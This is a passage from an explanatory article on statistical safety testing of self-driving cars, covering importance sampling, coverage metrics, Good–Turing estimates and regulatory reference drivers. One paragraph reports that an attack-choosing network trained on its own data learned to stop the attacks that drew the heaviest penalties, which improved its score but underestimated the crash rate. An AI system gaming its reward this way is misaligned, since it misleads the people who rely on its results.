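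A single factor of 1.11 does little harm. But if the simulator did this every tenth of a second for ten seconds, a run in which the van never cut in would have a weight of about 37,000. Such runs would be very rare, but a crash in one of them would outweigh all the other results.

Feng and colleagues therefore let all the traffic behave naturally most of the time. At critical moments, they use a formula to identify the most dangerous vehicle and the manoeuvre it could use to attack. A neural network then sets the probability of that attack, from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent. All other vehicles still behave naturally, so they don't affect the weight.

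The shortage of crashes also makes this network hard to train, because most simulated steps have nothing to do with a crash. Feng and colleagues propose dense reinforcement learning, which removes the uncritical steps from the training data. A step is uncritical if nothing the surrounding vehicles do at that moment would change the probability of a crash. In practice, Feng and colleagues identify these steps using an approximate measure of the risk of a crash within about a second.

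After removing uncritical steps, the method joins the remaining ones so that the result of a crash passes directly back to the steps that led to it. In one example, a vehicle cuts in and forces the ego vehicle to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle moves across and causes a crash. Training skips the 28 steps between these two events. Removing uncritical steps reduces the variance of the gradient without changing its expected value, as in Liu and Feng's argument about the curse of rarity.

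To measure the benefit of dense learning, the researchers trained a separate network to control eight vehicles and cause as many crashes as possible. The network learned to cause crashes with dense learning, which discarded 99.3 per cent of the steps, but made no progress with ordinary reinforcement learning on all the data.

The network that chooses when to attack has a different aim, which is to make the estimated crash rate as precise as possible. Its reward for a run is

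$$r(x)=-f(x)\,w(x)\,w_b(x)$$

where $w$ is the run's weight under the network's current attack probabilities and $w_b$ its weight under the probabilities that produced the training data. A run without a crash earns zero. A crash costs more if its weight is large, because a large weight means that the simulator stages that kind of crash too seldom.

The best possible score under this reward is zero, so a network that produces its own training data can improve its score by stopping the attacks that lead to heavily weighted crashes. In the experiments, a network trained this way underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues fixed the problem by collecting the training data with a constant attack probability of 1 per cent, which keeps producing heavily weighted crashes whatever the network has learned.

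### The highway and urban track tests

Feng and colleagues measured how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate, $\mu$, to within 30 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. This is a looser target than the one in the worked example, and plain simulation needs about $30/\mu$ tests to reach it.

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests with trained attackers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
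| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It drove on a four-kilometre highway loop with entrance and exit ramps in Ypsilanti, Michigan, and at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site in Ann Arbor, which imitates city streets. The other vehicles existed only in a simulator, which tracked the car's position so that they could react to it. This setup, which the researchers call augmented reality, allowed the virtual vehicles to crash into the car without damaging it.

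Feng and colleagues claim a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times, but the upper end comes only from the track tests. With the detailed traffic model, testing on each track would still have taken about 10,000 laps, so the researchers switched to a simpler one. The track results show that the method works with a real car, but they don't measure how often that car would crash in real traffic. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) announced a 99.99 per cent reduction in test miles, a 10,000-fold speed-up.

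The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio instead of detecting them with its sensors, so a car that failed to recognise other vehicles or a row of cones could have done just as well.

The best evidence that the weights work comes from the 400-metre simulation, where the researchers also ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic and found a crash rate that agreed with the weighted estimate. But at one crash in 6.3 million runs, those tests contained only about 37 crashes, so the rate they give has a typical error of about 16 per cent. The comparison would therefore reveal a large bias in the weighted estimate but could miss a small one.

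### Tests since 2025

Several of the same researchers have since used importance sampling to assess a newer version of Autoware. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated about 3,500 laps of Mcity, which took 936 hours of computing. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who built ScenGE.) They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about a thousand times the rate they used for human drivers in Michigan.

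Autoware crashed so often that plain simulation could have measured its crash rate to within 10 per cent in about 33,000 miles. The same precision would take about 33 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver, so importance sampling matters far more for a car that is nearly ready for public roads.

The new result is hard to compare with the one from 2023. The 21 million ordinary tests needed on the urban track imply only about 1.4 crashes per million tests. Both the software and the traffic model had changed, and the estimated rate depends on each of them.

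The simulation also exposed specific faults. In one, the self-driving car got stuck after Autoware planned a path around a vehicle that had edged into a roundabout. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. In another, the car stopped in the middle of an intersection for a vehicle that was facing a red light, because the software that predicts other vehicles' movements ignored traffic signals.

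As in 2023, the car received the other vehicles' true positions. Liu and colleagues name unrealistic sensor data and unrealistic human behaviour as the two main reasons such results may not hold on real roads.

*Sim2Val* (2025) compares a sample of real drives with simulations of the same scenes, then uses the relationship between the two to correct the results of a larger number of simulations. In one test, which measured how close the car came to other objects at intersections, 138 real samples paired with simulations gave as precise an estimate as 807 real samples alone. Every drive provides such a distance, but crashes are so rare that a few hundred real drives would probably contain none to compare.

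### When the natural frequency is wrong

A weight is only as accurate as the natural frequency $p$ used to calculate it. Suppose that dangerous cut-ins happen once in 5,000 merges, twice as often as the tester believes. The true crash rate is then two in a million, but the tester still gives each crash a weight of 0.0002 and estimates one in a million. Simulating 2 million merges instead of 20,000 would reduce the apparent error from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but the estimate would still be about one in a million.

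Real errors can be much larger. In *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025) described 2,916 cut-ins from the highD recordings of German motorways by the two vehicles' forward speeds, the other vehicle's sideways speed and the distance between them. They used two standard statistical methods to estimate how often every possible combination of these values occurs, then simulated the same driver model with each set of estimates. One method gave a collision probability about 40 times higher than the other.

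The two estimates differed so much because collisions happen only in extreme cut-ins, and the recordings contain very few of these. Kernel density estimation, which gave the higher figure, spreads some probability around each recorded cut-in, so it may overestimate how often extreme ones occur. Normalizing flows, which use a neural network, may underestimate this. The flows were a better fit overall to recordings that were not used to build the models, but not to the most extreme cut-ins. De Gelder and colleagues had no true collision rate to compare with, so they could not tell which estimate was closer.

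Repeating the calculation wouldn't have revealed the problem, because 50 repetitions with kernel density estimation on all the recordings gave almost identical answers.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes how Liu and colleagues fit their traffic model to real crash statistics. Each simulated driver occasionally fails to notice one of the six nearest vehicles, and the researchers raise or lower the frequency of each kind of error until the simulated crashes match real ones. They assume that doubling the frequency of an error doubles the crashes it causes. Since this is only roughly true, they change each frequency by at most a factor of two before rerunning the simulation and adjusting again.

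The resulting model produces 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The match is close partly because of the adjustment, and a model can have the right total crash rate even if it gets the frequency and danger of particular events wrong. For example, its cut-ins might happen twice as often as real ones but be half as dangerous to human drivers. The human crash rate would still be correct, but a self-driving car that crashes in 1 of every 100 cut-ins, mild or severe, would appear to crash twice as often as it really does.

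### When a few runs decide the result

In the worked example, merges without a cut-in make up half of the simulation but 99.99 per cent of real traffic, so each has a weight of about 2. This weight doesn't matter as long as the ego vehicle never crashes in these merges. But suppose a fault makes it crash in one in a million of them, raising its true crash rate to two in a million.

A test of 20,000 merges contains about 10,000 ordinary ones, so it has a 1 per cent chance of including a crash in one of them. In the other 99 per cent of tests, the estimate is about one in a million, half the true rate. When such a crash does occur, it has 10,000 times the weight of a crash after a cut-in, and the estimate rises to about 101 in a million. Over many tests, the estimates average out to the true rate.

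Testers can check for uneven weights by calculating the effective sample size:

$$n_e=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size of a set of weighted runs is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative. Owen gives the example of a software project that should take 15 days, and asks how likely it is to take more than 70. He first made every task in the simulation take about four times as long. Of 10,000 runs, one had 43 per cent of the total weight, and the effective sample size was 4.9. He then lengthened only the four tasks that determine when the project finishes. With 200,000 runs, the effective sample size was about 7,470. Feng and colleagues benefit in the same way by changing traffic only at critical moments.

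Another precaution is to draw a fixed share of runs from natural traffic. If that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10. But this cap cannot prevent the problem in the merge example, where a weight of only 2 far outweighs crashes with a weight of 0.0002.

Large weights often arise because the tester has wrongly guessed which situations are difficult for the car. Liu and colleagues use a model of human driving as a stand-in for the car to decide which moments are critical. A line of cones would rarely confuse a human driver, so such a model would not rate it as dangerous. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) warn that a test may underestimate the car's crash rate if the stand-in doesn't share all the car's weaknesses. They use several stand-ins and adjust how much each one counts as results come in, which made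 tests of overtaking more efficient. This method still requires at least one stand-in to have the same weakness as the car.

### When a hazard never appears

If the simulator never stages a hazard, that hazard adds nothing to the estimated crash rate. Sometimes the traffic model allows a hazard, but the search for failures misses it. Owen shows this with a method that repeatedly adjusts its sampling towards the failures it has found. In a problem with two equally likely kinds of failure, the method concentrated on one, and its estimate was about half the true probability.

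Newer methods train neural networks to generate failures directly, and *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) lists several that combine such networks with importance sampling. These networks can also miss some failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a network that covered 80 per cent of the known failures in one driving scene, by the paper's measure, but missed a few very rare ones with unusual sideways movement. If some runs are drawn from natural traffic, such failures can still occur, but they may be too rare to turn up.

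A hazard missing from the traffic model is harder to account for, because the model gives it a natural frequency of zero and no choice of sampling can add it to the crash estimate. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles. They say the method could include other conditions, such as weather, but only with a lot of data on how often those conditions occur.

Suppose that 1 in 100,000 merges leads into a lane closed by cones, and the self-driving car crashes in 1 of every 20 such closures. These crashes raise the true rate from 1.0 to 1.5 per million merges. A test without cones would still give an estimate of 1.0, with a typical error of 10 per cent. A tester who knew about the closures could simulate them separately and add those crashes to the estimate, but would need to know how often cars encounter closures.

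## How can one tell how many of the worst cases are covered?

A crash rate estimated in simulation leaves out any hazard that the simulator never includes. Testers therefore also need to know the tests' coverage, which is the share of relevant situations they contain. Coverage depends on how a situation is defined, and testers use four main definitions.

| Coverage of | Question it answers | Examples for a merge |
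|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Do the tests include all the conditions in which the car is meant to work? | Rain, darkness, short ramps |
| Scenario categories | Do they include every kind of encounter? | A cut-in, a van alongside |
| Parameter ranges and combinations | Do they include enough versions of each kind? | Gaps of 5 to 50 metres, on wet and dry roads |
| Failure types | Have they revealed every way in which the car goes wrong? | Misjudging a van's speed, missing a cone |

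### Conditions and kinds of encounter

The researchers who later compared two estimates of dangerous cut-ins, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, proposed a measure that combines conditions with kinds of encounter. They sort recorded driving into scenario categories, such as a cut-in, and add tags for details, such as a truck nearby. With $K$ tags and $M$ categories, coverage is

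$$\text{Coverage}(n)=\frac{1}{n\,K\,M}\sum_{L}\sum_{C}\min\big(n,\,N(L,C)\big)$$

where $N(L,C)$ is the number of scenarios in category $C$ with tag $L$, and $n$ is the number of examples the tester wants of each pairing. Examples beyond $n$ earn no extra credit, so thousands of easy cut-ins cannot make up for a missing kind of merge.

De Gelder and colleagues tried the measure on the highD recordings of German motorways, with ten categories and 18 tags. All 180 pairings of category and tag had at least ten examples, so coverage was 100 per cent for $n=10$. For $n=100$, their published counts give about 97 per cent overall, but only 81 per cent for merging into an occupied lane, which means moving between two vehicles. The recordings contained 819 such merges among more than 200,000 scenarios, and another vehicle was level with the ego vehicle in the lane to its left in only 17 of those merges.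 All 18 tags described road users, so even a perfect score would not show whether the recordings covered rain, darkness or roadworks.

A separate measure is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one category. It was about 75 per cent, and adding a category for an empty lane ahead would raise it to 100 per cent. Replacing all the categories with just two, "driving on a motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would also raise it to 100 per cent, but de Gelder and colleagues warn that such broad categories can miss important details.

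Developers can also compare simulated scenes with real ones. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) represents each scene as a network of road users, linked by relations such as following or driving alongside. Mühlenstädt and Bause looked for 18 common patterns in 17,000 scenes recorded in six US cities and 2,050 generated in the CARLA simulator. One pattern, in which a vehicle ahead moves out of the lane at an intersection, appeared in 8.2 per cent of the recorded scenes but only 0.3 per cent of the simulated ones, or about six scenes. A measure based only on whether the pattern appeared would have counted it as covered. They attribute the gap to their largely random method of generating traffic, which a developer could change.

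### How finely to divide traffic

According to *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), safety guidelines require well-defined coverage but leave the boundaries between categories to each field's standards or, if there are none, to expert judgement.

The choice can determine whether a dataset counts as complete. By the same arithmetic as for miles without a death, a tester needs about $3/p$ encounters for a 95 per cent chance of seeing, at least once, a type that makes up a share $p$ of them. For a type that makes up one encounter in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 encounters. Seeing every type takes more encounters when several are rare, because any one of them may still be missing.

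Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, used a neural network to sort highD scenes into categories. They then calculated how many scenes would be needed to include, with 95 per cent confidence, every known category and an undiscovered one that makes up one scene in 1,000. This took 3,853 scenes with 64 categories and 35,773 with 253. Their training data contained 9,841 scenes, which is enough for 64 categories but not for 253.

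These figures are approximate because the full calculation would have required trillions of simulation runs. The researchers also selected roughly equal numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and scenes without a lane change, so the frequencies do not match real traffic. Using too few categories groups dissimilar scenes together, but Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the right number.

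### Testing combinations

Each category still contains many possible scenes. Suppose a developer describes a merge by eight parameters, such as the vehicles' speeds, the gap between them, the length of the lane and the wetness of the road, and tests five values of each. That gives $5^8=390{,}625$ combinations, which would take about nine months to test at a minute each.

Pairwise testing requires only that every value of each parameter appear at least once with every value of every other parameter. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, 700 in total. Each test contains 28 of these combinations, so the developer needs at least 25 tests. Fewer than 50 are enough, and they would take less than an hour.

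Tests that cover every pair of values can still miss a failure that requires three things at once. For example, the car might crash only when the lane is short, the road is wet and the van speeds up. Eight parameters with five values each give 7,000 combinations of three values. A set of 49 tests that covers every pair contains at most 2,744 of these, or 39 per cent, so it may well miss the crash.

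Covering every combination of three values takes at least 125 tests, and every combination of four at least 625. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies of real software in which tests covering combinations of two to four values could find more than 90 per cent of failures. That finding may not hold for driving, where a failure can depend on many small details of how several vehicles move.

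*ComOpT* (2021) applies this kind of testing to driving and leaves out impossible combinations, such as a left turn on a straight road. It found numerous failures in Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, according to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022). This shows that the method can find faults, but it doesn't show what share of them it finds.

Even all 390,625 tests could miss a failure that occurs between the chosen values. If the developer tests gaps of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres, the tests will miss a fault that appears only between 12 and 15 metres. They could also miss the Autoware fault at a roundabout, which required a particular relative position of two vehicles. Testing ten values per parameter instead of five raises the number of combinations to 100 million, but the number of pairs only to 2,800. The 2019 paper instead uses combinatorial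 tests for parameters with separate values, such as the type of vehicle, and a search for failures for continuous parameters.

### Estimating what has never been seen

A tester can estimate how often a car will meet a type of scenario missing from the data without knowing what that type is. The method, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses $f_1$, the number of types that appeared exactly once in $n$ encounters:

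$$\hat P_{\text{unseen}}\approx\frac{f_1}{n}$$

If 12 scenario types appear exactly once in 10,000 encounters, about 0.12 per cent of future encounters will be of an unseen type. This is because each of those 12 encounters would have been new to anyone who had seen the other 9,999, while the type of any other encounter would have been familiar. The next encounter should be new about as often.

A fleet with a million encounters a week would therefore meet an unseen type about 1,200 times in the first week. The estimate is rough, because chance could easily have produced 8 or 16 such types instead of 12. It also doesn't show whether the 0.12 per cent is made up of a handful of types or thousands.

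The method assumes that encounters are independent and that future traffic will resemble past traffic. Recordings from Phoenix in summer cannot show how often a car will meet something new in a snowy city. Clustered events can also make the estimate too low, because they remove types from the group seen only once. The five Waymos that drove past closure signs in Phoenix on one day in April 2026 would count as five sightings, although they may all have met the same closure.

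Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) point out in *Blind-Spot Mass* that coarse categories also make the estimate too low. They extend the method from types with no examples to types with too few, and illustrate it with data from wearable motion sensors and hospital records. In one set of sensor data, they divided 14 activities into 78 states by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, which increased the share of the data in states with too few examples. With a finer division, about 95 per cent of the data was in states with fewer than five examples. But they calculated these results from observed frequencies, which assign a probability of zero to anything unseen, so the results show how much the division matters but do not test the Good–Turing estimate.

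### When new types keep appearing

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, argues that new types of unsafe surprise may keep appearing for longer than anyone can afford to test. His slides for a NASA workshop (Koopman, 2018) compare two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Each car drives a billion test miles and meets about 1,000 surprises, and its developers fix every type they have seen.

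Suppose two cars each meet a surprise about once every million miles, and each is tested for about a billion miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. The test reveals each kind about ten times, so fixes can remove nearly all the danger. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. The test reveals only about 1 per cent of them, so after the fixes the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles on average.

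The Good–Turing estimate would distinguish the two cars. With 100 kinds, almost none would appear exactly once, so the estimated share of future surprises that are of an unseen kind would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, and the estimate would be 99 per cent. Koopman's argument is therefore less a reason to doubt the estimate than to doubt that fixing surprises one at a time will lower it.

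The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that each fix deals with only one kind of surprise. If each fix dealt with 50 related kinds, with little overlap between fixes, the developers would remove half the danger and double the distance between surprises. Koopman accepts that generalising from recorded driving will help in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), his summary of his argument.

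More recently, Koopman has argued in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that ordinary things can combine into a new situation. A car that stops at a sign on a fixed pole may go once the way is clear, but if a road worker is holding the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round. A tester who files both under "person beside a stop sign" counts them as one familiar type, so the Good–Turing estimate comes out too low.

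Koopman also points out that retraining sometimes fails to fix a known problem. He thinks it will take at least a decade to catch enough of these cases, if anyone can do it at all. Until then, he expects robotaxis to depend on remote human assistants, who can help only if the car detects that it needs them.

### Known and unknown hazards

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken. It sorts scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developer knows about them. The table gives examples for a merge.

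| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A van slows down to let the car in | A van speeds up where the car's sensors cannot see it |
| **Unknown** | An unfamiliar sign that the car can safely ignore | A kind of lane closure that nobody thought to test |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups. They look for unknown hazards through tests and road monitoring. Once they know about a hazard, they can change the software or keep the car away from places where the hazard occurs.

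Measures based on scenario categories and parameters cover only known scenarios, because a developer has to describe a scenario before counting it. The Good–Turing estimate covers unknown scenarios but does not separate the hazardous from the harmless. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the SOTIF standard's criterion is whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is "sufficiently small", and the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if Koopman is right about the heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost too much, even for a car that handles all the known ones.

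### Full coverage without a single cone

A generator that only moves other vehicles can achieve full coverage of its parameters without ever producing a lane closed by cones. If all eight parameters of a merge describe the vehicles, for example, running all 390,625 combinations gives 100 per cent coverage.

Adding a ninth parameter, whether cones close the lane, doubles the number of combinations to 781,250, so the same tests cover only half of them. But pairwise coverage falls only to 95 per cent, or 740 of 780 pairs, because the tests have paired every vehicle setting with an open lane. A developer who looked only at the pairwise figure might think the work was nearly finished.

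The Good–Turing estimate cannot reveal the gap if the encounters come from the same generator, because the estimate falls to zero once every type the generator can produce has appeared many times. Real recordings help only if they include what is missing, and highD tracks cars and trucks, not cones. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) similarly notes that the coverage of methods that group scenes automatically depends on whether the features that describe each scene are complete.

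Averages can also hide a gap. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) scores scenario generators on six equally weighted criteria:

- types of road
- pedestrians and other vulnerable road users
- complexity of the road layout
- complexity of the interactions
- how much control the user has
- variety of traffic rules

None of these is specifically about roadworks. A generator with full marks on five criteria and the lowest mark, 0.1, on the sixth would still score 85 out of 100.

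To avoid such gaps, a developer can start with the conditions on real roads instead of the settings that the generator offers. If a real incident does not fit any existing category, the list is incomplete. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes European projects that link scenario databases from different regions and sources, including accident records. A condition missing from one database may be in another, but linking them won't help if none of them records cones.

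### Covering scenes and covering failures

Tests that include closed lanes may still miss how the car fails there. The car might stop correctly at 50 closures, then drive into the next one because a truck is hiding the first few cones. Coverage of scenes, or what the tests contained, is therefore different from coverage of failures, or how many of the car's weaknesses the tests revealed.

The number of distinct causes of failure is a more useful measure of coverage than the number of crashes, because many crashes can have the same cause. The 25 failures that Corso and colleagues first found with adaptive stress testing, for example, all followed the same pattern. But de Gelder and colleagues note that nobody can say what percentage of failures has been found, because nobody knows the total.

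The Good–Turing estimate can partly solve this problem. Suppose that a car crashes 200 times in simulated traffic with realistic frequencies, and that 30 of the causes appear only once. About 15 per cent of future crashes in that traffic would have a cause the developer has not yet seen. The calculation does not work for crashes produced by an adversary, because an adversary may cause the same kind of crash again and again.

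Coverage also does not give a crash rate. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out that the remaining risk is unknown even with 100 per cent coverage, because coverage measures which situations the tests included, not how often the car fails.

Finding more faults does not necessarily make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing ten such faults prevents one failure every 500 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 100 times as many. But if a fleet of 5,000 cars drove all year with one of these rare faults, it would cause about one failure a year.

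### Which gaps matter most?

A tester can rank gaps by how much harm they could cause. Op den Camp and de Gelder multiply a scenario's exposure, meaning how often it occurs, by the probability of a crash and the severity of the consequences. They then add up the results over the whole operational design domain:

$$\text{Risk}=\sum_{\text{scenarios}}\text{exposure}\times P(\text{crash})\times\text{severity}$$

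The table applies this to a million merges. It reuses the invented frequencies for cut-ins and closed lanes from the earlier crash-rate examples, and adds dense traffic and a severity score.

| Scene | Exposure | Crash probability | Crashes | Severity | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dangerous cut-in | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Lane closed by cones | 10 | 1 in 20 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |

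Dense traffic ranks first by exposure and by number of crashes, but last by harm. A set of tests that leaves out the closed lane covers two of the three kinds of scene, or 67 per cent. Its coverage is 99.99 per cent when the scenes are weighted by exposure, 86 per cent when weighted by crashes, and only 19 per cent when weighted by harm.

Real crashes also differ greatly in severity. According to *Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (2026), crashes between vehicles travelling in opposite directions make up about 2 per cent of all crashes, but about 3.2 per cent of these opposite-direction crashes are fatal. If another type of crash were ten times as common but only about 0.3 per cent fatal, it would account for roughly the same number of fatal crashes.

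The ranking depends on numbers that the tester may not have. The crash probability differs from car to car, and the tester can measure it only by testing the car in that scene. For an unseen type, the severity is unknown too. The 0.12 per cent of encounters in the Good–Turing example would account for 0.12 per cent of the harm if they were on average as harmful as the rest, but for more than half of it if they were 1,000 times as harmful.

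## Which accidents is a self-driving car expected to avoid?

When gaps are ranked by harm, the top one can be a crash that no car could avoid. If a truck crosses the median 20 metres ahead of the self-driving car and the two are closing at 50 metres per second, they collide 0.4 seconds later whatever the software does. Such a crash is useless for training, and a regulator who counted it as a failure could never approve any car. But a developer who is free to call crashes unavoidable can make a weak car look good. Developers and regulators therefore need a rule, fixed in advance, for which crashes count.

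STRIVE kept a scene if some path would have avoided the collision, even if finding that path required knowing in advance what everyone else would do. Regulators tend instead to expect the car to avoid any collision that a competent and careful human driver would have avoided. To apply this standard, a tester needs a reference driver, which is a model of such a person that can be run through the same scene in simulation.

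### The reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed within a motorway lane without constant supervision. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, calls it the first global regulation for approving automated driving systems. The UN Economic Commission for Europe, or UNECE, publishes the text, which includes an annex on three dangerous scenarios:

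- In a cut-in, another vehicle suddenly merges in front of the car.
- In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane, which may reveal something stationary.
- In a deceleration, the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes.

If a simulated competent and careful driver avoids the collision in one version of a scenario, that version counts as preventable, and the self-driving car must avoid the collision too. The annex includes two models of this driver, and testers can take guidance from either.

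The first driver can only brake. Cars wander a little within their lanes, so this driver ignores another vehicle until its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. Over the next 0.6 seconds the braking builds up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

The second driver anticipates danger. When another vehicle starts to move over on a path that would conflict with the car's, this driver compares the gap between them with the distance needed to stop safely if the other vehicle braked hard and the distance needed to slow to its speed if it kept going. If the gap is shorter than either distance, the driver begins to brake 0.75 seconds later, at up to 4 metres per second squared in milder cases and up to 6 in an emergency.

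Suppose the ego vehicle is on the freeway at 29 metres per second (65 mph). A car coming off a ramp at 20 metres per second (45 mph) starts to move over 20 metres ahead, drifting sideways at 1 metre per second. The gap closes at 9 metres per second, so the time to collision is 2.2 seconds. The first driver starts braking after

$$\frac{0.375}{1}+0.4+0.75\approx 1.53\ \text{seconds}$$

By then the gap has shrunk by 13.7 metres, leaving 6.3 metres. It shrinks by another 4.9 metres while the braking builds up. The ego vehicle is then still 6.7 metres per second faster than the merging car, and losing that difference at full braking takes $6.7^2/(2\times7.6)\approx3.0$ metres. The first driver therefore needs 7.9 metres to avoid a collision, which is more than the 6.3 metres available.

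| | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Braking starts after | 1.53 s | 0.75 s |
| Gap left at that moment | 6.3 m | 13.3 m |
| Gap needed to match speeds | 7.9 m | 11.5 m, even at 4 m/s² |
| Result | Collision at about 5 m/s | No collision |

The same merge is unpreventable under the first model but preventable under the second. With a starting gap of 15 metres, the driver in either model would have crashed. For gaps in between, the tester's choice between two permitted models can determine whether a crash counts against the car.

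UNECE expects automated systems to avoid some crashes that its human driver models cannot. In this merge, a car that began to brake half a second after the sideways movement started would have more than 15 metres left, about twice the distance it needs if it brakes as hard as the first model. A developer who used the first model to choose training scenes would discard this one, although the policy could learn to handle it. The reference driver is better suited to judging a finished car than to choosing its training scenes, for which a search for an escape or an estimate of regret is more useful.

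In the other two scenarios, whether a crash can be avoided depends on how far behind the car follows. UNECE's reference simulations use a two-second gap for cars travelling at up to 60 km/h. At that distance, the first driver can avoid any stopped vehicle that a cut-out reveals, and a vehicle ahead that brakes at up to 1 g. Crashes after cut-outs are harder to avoid at higher speeds. At 29 metres per second, the first driver needs about 97 metres to stop after noticing that the vehicle ahead has begun to leave the lane. If that vehicle is five metres long and swerves 30 metres before a stopped car, a driver two seconds behind has only 93 metres in which to stop, and hits the stopped car. A freeway crash into a car like the one that stopped on US 101 could therefore count as unpreventable.

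In all three scenarios, the ego vehicle keeps to its lane and another vehicle creates the danger. No scenario has the ego vehicle merge from a ramp or drive towards a row of cones.

### Foreseeable as well as preventable

ISO 34502, an international standard on scenario-based testing published in 2022, concentrates on scenarios that are reasonably foreseeable and in which a crash is reasonably preventable. Foreseeability limits the speeds, gaps and manoeuvres a developer has to consider. Within that range, the developer can use a reference driver to separate crashes the car should avoid from those it may not be able to.

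A van that speeds up beside a ramp is foreseeable, and a careful driver can usually let it pass. A truck reversing down the freeway may not be foreseeable, though an alert driver might well avoid it. The boundary between foreseeable and unforeseeable events is hard to draw from data because, as de Gelder and colleagues found, standard statistical models can give very different results for extreme cut-ins. A limit such as "once in a million cut-ins" could therefore correspond to cut-ins of very different severity, depending on the model.

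Closed lanes are a much easier case. Road authorities plan most of them and mark them with signs, and human drivers rarely have trouble staying out. By both tests, a self-driving car should avoid the closed-lane entries that led to Waymo's recalls. A traffic break is less clear-cut, but it is a routine police procedure, and the other drivers on Interstate 280 understood it.

### Waymo's attentive driver

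Waymo has its own reference driver. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a testing programme that stages urgent situations caused by other road users and compares the car with a simulated agent whose reactions, steering and braking are based on data from real drivers. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) calls the later version of this agent NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), meaning a driver who is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

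Regulation 157 gives its drivers fixed reaction times. NIEON's varies with the situation, following a model that Engström and colleagues published in 2022:

$$t_{\text{response}}=c+k\,t_{\text{ramp-up}}$$

The ramp-up time is the time between the first sign of trouble and an obvious conflict. With invented values of $c=0.4$ seconds and $k=0.6$, a driver would respond in 0.7 seconds to a van that swings across in half a second, and in 1.6 seconds to one that drifts over in two seconds. This is more realistic than a single response time, because people react sooner to an abrupt movement than to a gradual one.

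The intercept $c$ sets how strict the test is, and Waymo chooses it. Lowering it by 0.2 seconds makes the driver 0.2 seconds faster in every scene, like choosing someone from a quicker part of the population. Waymo then compares the car with NIEON on two measures, one for all collisions and one for those that cause injury. According to the 2022 paper, the choice of intercept reflects the lowest level of risk the company considers acceptable, and other tests with their own criteria supplement this one.

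The tests cover only the responder's role, in which someone else starts the conflict, such as when a van speeds up to close a gap on a ramp. They leave out a Waymo that creates a hazard by stopping in a freeway lane, and one that drives between cones with nobody nearby.

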